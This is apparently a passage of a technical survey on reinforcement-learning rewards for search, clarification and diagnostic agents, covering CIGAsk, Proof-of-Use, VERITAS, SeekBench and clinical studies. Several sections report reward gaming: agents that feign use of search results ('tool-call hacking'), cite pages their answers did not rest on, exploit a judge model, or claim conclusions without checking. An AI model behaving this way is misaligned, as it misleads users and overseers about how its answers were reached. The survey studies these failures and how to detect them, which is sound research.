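The rescaling also causes a problem on questions whose answers the model already knows. It divides each score by the typical size of the scores for that question. If every search changes the answer's log-probability by only about 0.001, the trainer treats these tiny changes much like large ones, just as GRPO magnifies a small search penalty.

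### Does more thinking lead to more looking?

All three models in the RLVB experiments reason before they act, but without a belief line, they gave between 81% and 97% of their HiddenGames answers before they had enough evidence. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep looking for evidence.

*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (ICML 2026) tested this by separating the skill of gathering evidence from that of drawing conclusions from it. It compared people and a wide range of language models with the best possible strategy for each skill. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence. The Pandora's Box test in Calibrate-Then-Act fits this pattern, since reasoning helped most when the prompt already supplied the probabilities.

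Experiments with bandit problems give a more mixed answer. In these, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. The player may try an option because it is uncertain (directed exploration) or choose inconsistently (random exploration). *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) varied the amount of thinking in OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With two options, more thinking reduced random exploration and, in o3-mini, raised directed exploration above the human level. Thinking can therefore make a model seek information more deliberately, but the effect varies between models, and both models tested are now old.

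A bandit player also differs from a search agent in that it never has to decide whether to stop looking and commit to an answer, because every choice in a bandit problem yields both a reward and information.

### From games to the web

RoboQuest is the best evidence that what agents learn from RLVB can transfer to tasks without an exact posterior. The agents trained on games and then waited for more evidence in simulated kitchens, where their average accuracy rose by almost 25 points. But RoboQuest is still a closed world in which the designers wrote the list of requirements, about one action in five met a new requirement, and the observations were reliable. Sin and colleagues did not test their agents on web search.

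On the web, a trainer can't list every possible answer, and even with such a list, the posterior would depend on facts that nobody knows. Suppose a library closes at either five or six, both equally likely, and each web page about it has an 80% chance of being right. One page that gives five o'clock raises the probability of that answer to 0.80. If three independent pages agree, the probability is

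$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.985,$$

which is enough to answer by the standard of 0.95. If two of the pages copied the third, the probability is still 0.80 and the agent should keep looking. A teacher that didn't know about the copying would reward the agent for stopping too soon.

A trainer could estimate the posterior instead, as Sun and colleagues did when they fitted a curve for the reliability of a model's conclusions. The agent's reward would then depend on the estimator, so the agent would learn any systematic error in it. Another option is to build a closed collection of documents in which the trainer knows which pages bear on each question, which copy others and which are wrong. That would preserve a nearly exact posterior, but the agent would train on a less realistic web.

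Medical cases are a middle ground, because a patient's file is limited but the diagnosis may remain uncertain. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues had 32 models request data on blood-cancer cases over three rounds before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan. Specialists could list the results that each diagnosis requires, much as RoboQuest lists its requirements, and a trainer could then penalise a model for making a diagnosis without those results.

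The quality of the steps would matter more on the web than in these games. RLVB's gains were largest where every valid step added evidence, as with the cups and lamps. It brought no gain in Minesweeper and the key search, where a typical step added almost nothing. Many web searches also add almost nothing, so an agent that had learned only to put off its answer might keep running fruitless queries. It would also need a reward for better queries, as in ECHO, and some way to recognise when further searching is unlikely to help.

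## CIGAsk: rewarding useful questions to the user

Some missing information is known only to the user, so a model can't find it by searching the web or lifting a cup. Suppose someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", a tax figure, and the table lists one amount for 2018 and another for 2019. Rereading the table won't show which year the person means. The assistant must guess or ask, and asking takes the person's attention as well as computing time.

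Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking question a, after a conversation h, as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

where o is the user's reply, y is what the assistant then produces, and U is its worth to the user. If the two years are equally likely and a right answer is worth 1, answering at once is worth 0.5 and asking "Which year?" raises this to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If the conversation already makes 2019 95% likely, the question is worth only 0.05, and many users would rather have the answer straight away.

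### What an outcome reward teaches about asking

Most of the search agents in earlier sections trained on questions with a known answer and had nobody to reply to them, so asking the user a question couldn't bring in any information. Suppose that two of eight rollouts ask the user something, get no reply and earn 0. The other six answer, and the four that are right earn 1 each. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives asking an advantage of −1. The habit of answering immediately, like Search-R1's habit of searching, could then spread to requests where it does harm, in this case ambiguous ones. This argument is based on the form of the reward, not on an experiment.

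Even when someone does reply, rewarding only the final answer teaches a model little about asking. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, 16% of them ambiguous. GPT-4o played a user who knew the intended meaning. When rewarded only for its final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of ambiguous questions and 3.5% of clear ones. Before reinforcement learning, it had been trained to imitate about 1,300 example conversations, but it never asked for clarification when tested after that stage. Reinforcement learning therefore probably had few clarifying questions to reinforce, much as with the Llama model that stopped searching.

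### How CIGAsk scores a question

The method that the team proposes, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the token F1 of the answer. One is for what the user's reply contributed. CIGAsk measures this by deletion, as LOTAPO does for searches, but a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the right answer y* with and without the reply. The information gain is

$$IG = \log P_{ref}(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P_{ref}(y^* \mid \text{without reply}).$$

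If the reply "2019" raises the right answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.10. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question adds about 0.33 to the reward. If a vague question gets only a restatement of the request, the probability stays at 0.2 and the question adds nothing. The method caps the gain at 2, so a single question can add at most 0.6. To measure the gain, CIGAsk removes only the reply and keeps the question, so the model isn't rewarded for hints in its own wording.

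The second reward depends on a dataset label that marks each question as ambiguous or clear. On an ambiguous question, a rollout gets +0.30 if it asks the user at least once and −0.30 if it doesn't. On a clear question, it gets −0.30 for asking and 0 for answering directly.

GRPO depends on differences in reward, and asking scores 0.60 higher than not asking on ambiguous questions and 0.30 lower on clear ones. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, and apart from any effect on the answer, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third, so the reward can favor asking even when the question is probably unnecessary.

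The information gain affects only the clarification that earned it, while the other rewards apply to the whole rollout. CIGAsk compares each gain with the average for the clarifications in the same group. If only one of the five rollouts asks a question, its gain equals the average and has no effect. If two rollouts ask one question each, with gains of 1.10 and 0.90, the questions get +1 and −1, although both helped. The information gain can therefore help the model learn which questions work better, but something else has to get it to ask at all.

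### Why a frozen model does the scoring

If the model being trained scored its own questions, the reward for the same question and reply would change during training. Suppose the model gets better at guessing what users mean, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without the reply and 0.6 with it. The gain falls from 1.10 to 0.18. If the model instead gets worse at guessing, and gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1 without the reply and still 0.6 with it, the gain rises to 1.79. The model could therefore raise its reward by getting worse at answering without the reply.

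Li and colleagues tested this by letting the model being trained do the scoring. The resulting model had an F1 of 0.607, compared with 0.795 for CIGAsk and 0.683 for the answer reward alone, and it asked the user about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. A frozen scorer also has a weakness, because it keeps measuring what would have helped the starting model even after the trained model has become better at reading the tables.

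### How well CIGAsk works and how often it asks

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on the 1,952 PACIFIC test questions. The last two columns show how often the model asked for clarification.

| Method | F1 | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
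| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Answer reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer reward and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer reward and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk (all three) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the model's questions. Without the bonus, questions also failed about twice as often, for example because the model wrote the user's reply itself.

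By the dataset's labels, about three in five of CIGAsk's requests for clarification on PACIFIC are still unnecessary. Of every 100 questions, 16 are ambiguous and 84 are clear, and the model asks for clarification on about 14 of the ambiguous ones and 22 of the clear ones. This share depends heavily on the underlying model. With the same training, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774.

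All the results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to trust. Lowering the bonus from 0.30 to 0.10 reduced F1 to 0.702, below the 0.736 reached with no bonus. There is no obvious reason for a small bonus to be worse than none, so chance variation between runs is a plausible explanation. It could also explain some of the 0.051 gain from adding the information reward. The evidence for that reward is stronger at 3 billion parameters, where the model asked about as often without it, but its answers after asking scored close to zero.

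The team retrained the model on two more datasets. On AbgCoQA, which has questions about passages, F1 was 0.724, compared with 0.638 after imitation alone. On AmbigNQ, where 79% of the questions are ambiguous, exact matches rose from 10.9% to 51.1%. When the model trained on PACIFIC was tested on other datasets, it asked the user a question on only 5.6% of TriviaQA items and 9.4% of items in an open version of Natural Questions.

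### Paying for information the assistant lacked

CIGAsk needs a right answer for each question, and many requests don't have one. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used professional writing tasks, such as planning maths lessons. They gave the assistant the goal and the input material but hid the procedure and the requirements for the finished document. The assistant could ask a simulated user up to five questions. Each question earned a reward of 1 if the simulated user would draw on at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

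GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation, and a judge model checked it against the hidden requirements. The average score was 0.65 when a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked the questions, 0.50 when the untrained model asked them and 0.51 when GPT-4o did. Training Qwen to imitate synthetic conversations lowered its score to 0.46.

The reward is crude because it is the same for a trivial detail as for a vital one. As written, the formula gives another 1 for a second question about the same hidden sentence. It may also reward asking users to do the assistant's job. In the lesson-planning example, the trained model asked the user "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to how engaged the pupils are. The simulated user could answer because it had an expert's notes, but a teacher who wants help with a plan may be hoping the assistant knows the answer.

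Three annotators preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 62% of comparisons and preferred o3-mini's in 20%. But they judged how inspiring the questions would be in a brainstorming session, and didn't have to answer them.

### Letting a judge score the question

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on the question itself. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The model also earned a reward for correct format, but none for completing the task. The training data were about 25,000 synthetic conversations about bookings, built to contain ambiguities.

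After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 46.2% of booking tasks, up from 25.6%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. Good questions can therefore help an agent finish tasks even when training doesn't reward completion. But training with DPO on pairs of conversations with and without clarification reached 45.7%, so these results don't show that the judge works better than this simpler method.

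The format reward also favours asking, because a response gets full marks only if it contains both a reasoning section and a question. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing penalises needless questions. The shorter conversations suggest that the agent didn't ask many of them, but every training conversation needed clarification. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations and played the user in the tests, so the agent may have learned questions that suit that model.

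### Recovering what the user left out

Pranav M R and colleagues reward the assistant, Qwen3-8B, for how much of the user's intent it recovers. They start from a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 details, and turn the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant questions a simulated user and then writes its own full description. A judge checks this description for each hidden detail, and the reward is the fraction it includes, so recovering six of eight earns 0.75.

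The team trained one assistant with a patient user, who answered one question per hidden detail, and another with an impatient user, who could stop earlier. The impatient user's patience p had the distribution

$$P(p \le b) = (b/B)^{1.5},$$

where B is the maximum number of questions. The table shows the share of hidden details recovered on 78 test requests. The untrained model's results with impatient users follow from the reported differences.

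| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user | Impatient user, assistant may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% | about 13% |
| Trained with patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| Trained with impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 57.7% |

The gain comes almost entirely from asking, since the trained assistants were little better at guessing. But training with an impatient user brought no clear benefit, even when the assistant was then used with impatient users. The team had hoped this training would teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. It may have failed because the reward counted every hidden detail equally, so the assistant got no extra reward for asking about the important ones early.

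When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions. They got fewer answers than there were hidden details to recover, and recovered about 7 to 13 points less. During training, they had always asked until they used up their questions or the user stopped answering, so they learned from the reward what to ask but not when to stop.

### Requesting findings in diagnosis

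A diagnosis also begins with missing information, and stopping too early can be dangerous. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on simulated patients. In one task, it could request any of 18 findings before choosing between five actions, from routine care to emergency treatment. As in RLVB, the trainer can compute an exact posterior, here over the patient's condition. The training reward was

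$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t),$$

where U is the worth of the chosen action for that patient and n is the number of questions, each with a small price like the charge for a search in MASH. H is the entropy of the posterior, which measures how uncertain it is and is 0 at certainty. The weight λ was 0 in the version without information credit.

The intermediate entropy terms cancel, so the total credit depends only on the uncertainty at the start and end. Suppose there are two possible conditions, and an alarming finding raises the probability of an emergency from 10% to 50%. Entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, so an agent that stops there loses credit. If it continues until it confirms or rules out the emergency, it gets the full 0.33. This discourages stopping while uncertain, but it can also reward extra questions that wouldn't change the treatment.

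Without the credit, training often raised the average reward but taught the agent to commit too early, sometimes after one question. Adding the credit improved the agent's performance overall and on moderately severe cases across three training runs. The evidence on emergencies is limited because only 2 of the 60 test cases in this task were high-risk. In another experiment, the agent first learned careful questioning by imitation. Reinforcement learning then raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but it did worse on high-risk patients.

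Reinforcement learning doesn't always shorten consultations. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), the median simulated encounter grew from 18 to 23 turns during training. Clinicians compared results without knowing which model produced them. Their preference for the trained agent was strongest on the completeness of its information gathering, where they preferred it in 90.7% of comparisons.

Developers disagree on whether to reward an agent separately for gathering evidence. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests a reward that gives one fifth of its weight to the share of essential questions the agent asked. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) gives no separate reward, but in cases with a medical image, it gives only partial credit for a correct diagnosis if the agent never obtained the specialist's report. Under that rule, obtaining the report doesn't increase the reward if the diagnosis is wrong.

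*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for its choice of laboratory tests. The model reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, then lists possible diagnoses and requests tests. The reward is higher when the model places the right diagnosis high on a short list, and there is a bonus of 0.1 if a judge model rates the tests as able to distinguish between the listed diseases.

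The 7-billion-parameter model included the right diagnosis in its first list in 64.8% of cases, slightly more than the 63.6% for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. After test results arrived, it named the right disease in 38.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for QwQ. It had evidently learned to propose possible diagnoses better than to use evidence to choose between them. The team left its simulated laboratory out of training, so the model never received results for the examinations it requested. The bonus therefore rewarded requests that looked sensible, whether or not the results would have helped.

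### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users make this training practical, but they are unusually good at answering. The simulated user in CIGAsk knows exactly what it means, answers only the point in question and objects to vague questions. Murphy and Saenz's simulated patients never misremember a symptom. A poor simulator can ruin the training signal. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the CIGAsk user, F1 fell to 0.677, and a manual check found that only one of eight replies matched the intended meaning. For instance, when asked which expense it meant, the model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A 7-billion-parameter model was right in all eight cases and gave an F1 of 0.783, close to GPT-4o's result.

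The best evidence about real people comes from Pranav M R and colleagues, who tested their patient-trained assistant with 76 participants over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a picture, wrote a request for a similar one, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The table gives averages per round. Similarity gain is how much closer the final image came to the target than an image made from the participant's first request.

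| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Similarity gain | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The skill transferred to real people, who got closer matches in less time with the trained assistant. They also answered fewer questions with it, perhaps because they stopped when they felt they had said enough. In the simulation, by contrast, the impatient user's patience didn't depend on what the assistant asked. The improvement over the untrained model was smaller than with simulated users, possibly because participants' first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words.

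The number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on users. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so people had to read and write more in each exchange. The training reward was based on the details recovered and did not depend on the length of the questions.

The task was also easier than many real requests because participants could look at the target picture throughout. Someone planning a kitchen may not know what they want until they see some options, and a question about the worktop may lead them to invent a preference. Recovered intent has no clear meaning in such cases, because the user didn't start with a complete intent.

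None of these experiments uses people's behaviour to set the penalty for asking a question. Murphy and Saenz set it at 0.03, CIGAsk's penalty of 0.30 applies only to clear requests, and SpeakRL has no penalty. Developers could estimate one from records of when people stop answering, like those from the picture study.

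## Proof-of-Use: rewarding answers that rest on the evidence

An agent can ask a good question or run a good search, then ignore the reply and answer from memory. If the answer is right, a reward based only on correctness still gives it full credit. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They define it as earning a high reward through well-formed tool calls and right answers, with reasoning that doesn't depend on what the tools return.

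They trace the problem to the standard reward for such agents,

$$R = \lambda R_{format} + (1-\lambda) R_{answer},$$

where λ is the weight given to correct format. Neither term depends on the content of the search results, and neither does Search-R1's exact-match reward. Ma and colleagues expect tool-call hacking more with search tools than with calculators or code, whose output often goes straight into the answer.

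### Detecting tool-call hacking

One sign is that the agent settles on a single tool. The team retrained DeepResearcher, an agent that can search the web and open pages, with an extra tool that looks up facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). They measured how evenly it spread its calls over K tools as

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K},$$

where p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i. The value is 1 for equal use of all tools and 0 for use of only one. It fell during training. In the tests, 94.6% of the agent's calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page. If the third tool got the other 2.2%, the value was about 0.22.

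An agent that uses few tools isn't necessarily ignoring their results. Web search may suit most questions, and an agent could spread its calls evenly across tools without reading any of the results. The original DeepResearcher also trained only on questions that its starting model had failed ten times, so right answers almost had to come from the tool results.

In its other, more direct test, the team replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on. The Proof-of-Use agent, which had practised on corrupted results during training, marked the result as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. The team describes this pattern as consistent but gives only one example for each agent and no count, so the test shows that tool-call hacking happens but not how often.

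### The parts of the reward

In Proof-of-Use, every piece of evidence a tool returns has an ID. After each result, the agent must state whether it was helpful (yes or no) and list the IDs of the evidence it will use. Three rewards are based on this information.

The citation reward is +1 for a step if the statement has the right format, the IDs exist, and the agent cites something after "yes" and nothing after "no". Otherwise it is −1. The trainer averages these rewards over the steps.

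The sensitivity reward tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. Let q be the probability the model gives to "yes". If the verdict was "yes", the trainer swaps the cited text for text on an unrelated topic and measures the new probability q′. If the verdict was "no", the trainer replaces one document with a passage, written by a language model, that is relevant to the query but may be false. The reward is

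$$R_{sens} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{after "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{after "no".} \end{cases}$$

If spoiling the evidence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.20, the step gets a reward of 0.70, but if the probability only falls to 0.88, the reward is 0.02. To save computation, the main experiments test one step per rollout.

The answer reward combines support and correctness. A judge model scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and another score measures whether the answer is right:

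$$R_a = \alpha R_{support} + (1-\alpha) R_{correct}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})).$$

Here c̄ is the agent's recent accuracy, τ is a threshold, κ sets how sharply the weight changes, and σ is again the logistic function. For example, with τ at 0.5 and κ at 10, support gets 88% of the weight when accuracy is 30% and 12% when accuracy is 70%. So the agent first learns to give answers that its sources support, and later to give correct ones.

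The final reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 for a badly formatted rollout. This average strongly favours searching, so Proof-of-Use does not remedy over-searching. Suppose support has 12% of the weight. An agent that answers correctly from memory without searching gets nothing for citation or support, so it earns 0.88/3 = 0.29. An agent that searches and formats its citations properly but gives a wrong, unsupported answer earns 0.33, even if its sensitivity score is 0.

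### Results of Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They first trained it to imitate rollouts written by GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows the average of the reported scores on those two datasets and five others.

| Agent | Token F1 | Right according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Wikipedia copy | 49.2% | 54.2% |
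| DeepResearcher | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| DeepResearcher with the extra tool | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Proof-of-Use | 57.2% | 67.4% |

Proof-of-Use had the highest judged accuracy on all seven datasets. Its lead in token F1 was smaller, and on that measure Search-R1 beat it on HotpotQA, while DeepResearcher beat it on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Part of its lead in judged accuracy may come from training, because its correctness reward was also a judge's score.

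The agent also handled unfamiliar tools better than DeepResearcher did. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the team added a specialist search tool that the agent had never used. Proof-of-Use scored 45.6%, against 38.9% for DeepResearcher. When the team also added an irrelevant tool, Proof-of-Use lost 1.7 points and DeepResearcher lost 7.1.

Proof-of-Use reports its ablations only as learning curves. Testing two steps per rollout for sensitivity made training steadier and raised the final score. A fixed mix of support and correctness rewards slowed learning and lowered the score, and removing the support reward often made training collapse. The paper reports no agent that imitated GPT-5 and then trained on correctness alone, so the imitation stage could explain part of the lead over DeepResearcher. It also does not report how often the finished agent's answer changes when the evidence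 changes, although that is what its definition of tool-call hacking is about.

### VERITAS and its three links

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, break the use of evidence into three links, and their method, VERITAS, rewards an agent for keeping them intact:

- From reasoning to query: the agent searches for what its reasoning said was missing.
- From retrieved information to reasoning: the next stretch of reasoning draws on the results and doesn't contradict or ignore them.
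- From reasoning to answer: the last stretch of reasoning supports the answer.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the first two. For the third, the team checked whether the answer's words appeared in the final reasoning. Each cell below gives the result on Natural Questions, then on HotpotQA. ReSearch and DeSA are the agents discussed earlier, and all the models have 7 billion parameters.

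| Agent | Exact match | Reasoning to query | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0%, 43.3% | 93.5%, 81.7% | 68.5%, 56.4% | 80.8%, 77.4% |
| ReSearch | 39.6%, 40.6% | 86.9%, 80.8% | 70.7%, 58.6% | 87.7%, 91.2% |
| DeSA | 46.8%, 42.4% | 62.7%, 25.6% | 25.5%, 16.0% | 57.5%, 48.5% |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 48.8%, 43.6% | 90.6%, 82.7% | 24.1%, 23.6% | 3.2%, 12.2% |

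The queries from Search-R1 and ReSearch usually matched their stated information needs, but over 40% of their reasoning after a HotpotQA search did not use the results properly. DeSA was much worse at using search results, though its accuracy was similar.

The last row is harder to interpret. The team read some of this model's rollouts and found that it often went straight from search results to another query without writing anything about the results, until it ran out of searches and had to answer. Yet it was as accurate as ordinary Search-R1, so it must often have used evidence that its written reasoning never mentioned. The scores miss this use because they measure only what an agent writes about its evidence.

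### What rewarding the links did to accuracy

Xu and colleagues added two small rewards to the exact-match reward, with a weight of 0.05 for the link from information to reasoning and 0.02 for the link from reasoning to answer. They left out the link to the query because it was already strong. Calling Claude for every rollout would have been too slow, so they replaced it with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 examples labelled by an earlier Claude model. The smaller model agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 cases. The new rewards started only after a first pass through the training data on exact match alone. The results are averages over seven question sets.

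| Reward | Exact match | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Plus information to reasoning | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Plus reasoning to answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Plus both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

Rewarding the links did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly. The model in the second row scored higher than Search-R1 on all seven sets, and three training runs gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. But the team didn't repeat the Search-R1 training, so a weak baseline run could account for some of the 1.6-point gain.

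The paper concludes that better reasoning led to better answers, but the results on individual question sets don't fit this conclusion well. On Natural Questions, the score for using retrieved information rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, while accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by 4.2 points, while the score rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%.

### SeekBench: what answer scores miss

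SeekBench (ICLR 2026) evaluates how agents search but does not train them. In the preprint, *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three experts annotate 190 rollouts, then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 more, from six agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The labels cover three skills: grounding reasoning in evidence, recovering from poor search results, and judging whether the evidence is enough.

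The untrained model prompted with examples had the highest share of grounded reasoning steps, at 27%, compared with 8% for Search-R1. The preprint concludes that reinforcement learning fails to teach grounded reasoning. But its labelling rule counts a step as ungrounded if it contains a plan and no factual claim, which lowers the scores of agents that plan often. Of the steps in which Search-R1 summarised what it had found, 63% were grounded, the highest share of any model for that kind of step.

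A case from the preprint shows how hard this is to judge. When asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5, ReSearch found a page that listed Jack Dee as the winner of the first series in 2001. It wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched again, and answered "Jack Dee", which the benchmark marks as right. The preprint presents the extra searching as a failure to use conclusive evidence. However, the 2001 series ran on the BBC and Channel 4, and Channel 5 didn't take over the programme until 2011, so the agent was right to doubt which series was meant and wrong to drop that doubt.

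Agents recovered from poor results fastest by refining the query or asking a follow-up, while repeating a query rarely helped. ASearcher, the most accurate agent, also recovered best, partly because the measure counts every rollout with a correct final answer as recovered.

For the third skill, evidence counts as good if the results are clear and sufficient. The table shows how often each agent answered without ever having good evidence, and how often it had good evidence but never answered.

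| Agent | Token F1 | Answered without good evidence | Good evidence, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Prompted with examples | 36.0% | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 38.3% | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 39.8% | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 39.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |

All four trained agents answered without good evidence less often than the untrained ones, although their training did not reward waiting for it. Search-R1 was the most careful, but in almost a fifth of its rollouts it had good evidence and gave no answer. ASearcher had nearly the same F1 as Search-R1 but a very different balance of these two errors, which an answer score does not show.

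The true number of premature answers may be higher, because the judge here only compares each set of results with the query that produced it, whereas RLVB could check evidence against an exact posterior. In the earlier fragrance example, a page naming Britney Spears would count as good evidence, even though the question asks for her birthplace.

The team also had Search-R1 answer from the evidence that the untrained model had gathered. Search-R1 scored 3.5 F1 points higher than the untrained model did with the same evidence, which is about 60% of the 5.8-point gap between the two agents. Much of Search-R1's gain from training therefore appears to come from turning evidence into answers better, rather than from finding better evidence.

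### Claims made without an available check

Some agents make claims without using an available check. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, an August preprint, independent researcher Bronder (2026) gave models a small table of candidates and a rule for choosing one. One relevant entry was missing. The instructions said that a missing entry meant "unknown, not false", prohibited assumptions, and allowed one tool call that would reveal the entry.

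Qwen3-32B called the tool in 469 of 512 first responses. In 33 (6.4%), it named a candidate as established, a conclusion the visible table could not support. Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, called the tool all 512 times. Each prompt ran twice with different random seeds, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced Qwen's error did so only once, so chance played a large part in it.

Bronder then resumed each of the 33 conversations from the point of the claim, using three tool responses that differed by a single character. Qwen withdrew its claim all 33 times when the response ruled out the candidate. It kept the claim all 33 times when the response confirmed the candidate, and all 33 times when the response contained no information. Whether Qwen withdrew the claim therefore depended on the content of the response, and an extra turn to reconsider had no effect on its own. This kind of evidence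 is missing for the Proof-of-Use agent.

In a separate experiment on 64 cases, a program tried every possible value of the missing entry whenever Qwen made a claim. If different values led to different answers, the program requested the evidence. It caught 21 unsupported claims, 11 of which happened to be right. With the evidence, all 64 answers were correct.

The findings apply only to two fixed set-ups and two kinds of artificial task. They don't show how often deployed models skip checks, and they can't be used to rank the two models, because the models had different prompts and tool formats. Gemma ran with sampling settings meant for Qwen and was never given a complete table, so it might simply call the tool every time. Bronder trained neither model, so the study can't show which rewards produced the behaviour.

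### Can an agent satisfy these rewards by show?

An agent can earn the full citation reward in Proof-of-Use without using the evidence, by saying "yes" and citing any real ID. The sensitivity reward makes this harder because the verdict must change with the evidence. But an agent that only checks whether a passage is on topic would pass, and could still answer from memory. The replacement passage after a "no" need not be true, so the agent earns more by accepting a plausible falsehood as helpful.

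The support reward has a different gap, because an agent can earn it by citing a page that its answer didn't depend on. Suppose an agent remembers that the Central Library closes at five, then searches for a page that says so and cites it. This does little harm to a user who wants to check the claim. It does more harm if the library has changed its hours and the agent ignores the current page and cites an old one that matches its memory. Nakano and colleagues saw a similar risk in WebGPT, whose reward favoured references that looked convincing.

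VERITAS provides some evidence on whether this happens. When Xu and colleagues rewarded the use of retrieved information from the start of training, the score for using it reached 76.6%, compared with 69.7% when they introduced the reward later, but accuracy was 43.3% instead of 44.7%. They describe this as reward hacking. They may be right, but accuracy was no worse than Search-R1's, so the agent may instead have become more faithful without becoming more accurate. The final scores can't settle the question because they come from the same 14-billion-parameter model that gave the reward, so an agent that had learned to exploit that model's errors would also score well. People could have settled it by reading the rollouts.

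A stronger reward would test the answer itself. A trainer could change a fact in the retrieved page and check whether the answer changes with it, as Bronder did with the tool's response. Each test needs extra computation, and careless use would train agents to believe whatever they read, even when their memory is right and the page is wrong. A trainer could instead ask about invented or private facts, which the model can't recall. A right answer must then come from the evidence or a lucky guess, so even a plain outcome reward encourages the agent to use what the search returns. But such questions give the agent no practice in handling pages that contradict something it knows.

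## Released models with web search

Most of the agents described so far were small models whose rewards the researchers chose. Outside researchers can't choose the rewards for released models such as Claude and GPT, but they can measure how these models use evidence. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sources the models cite support their claims. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers about 95% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, so the team wrote harder questions.

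### HalluHard: checking what models cite

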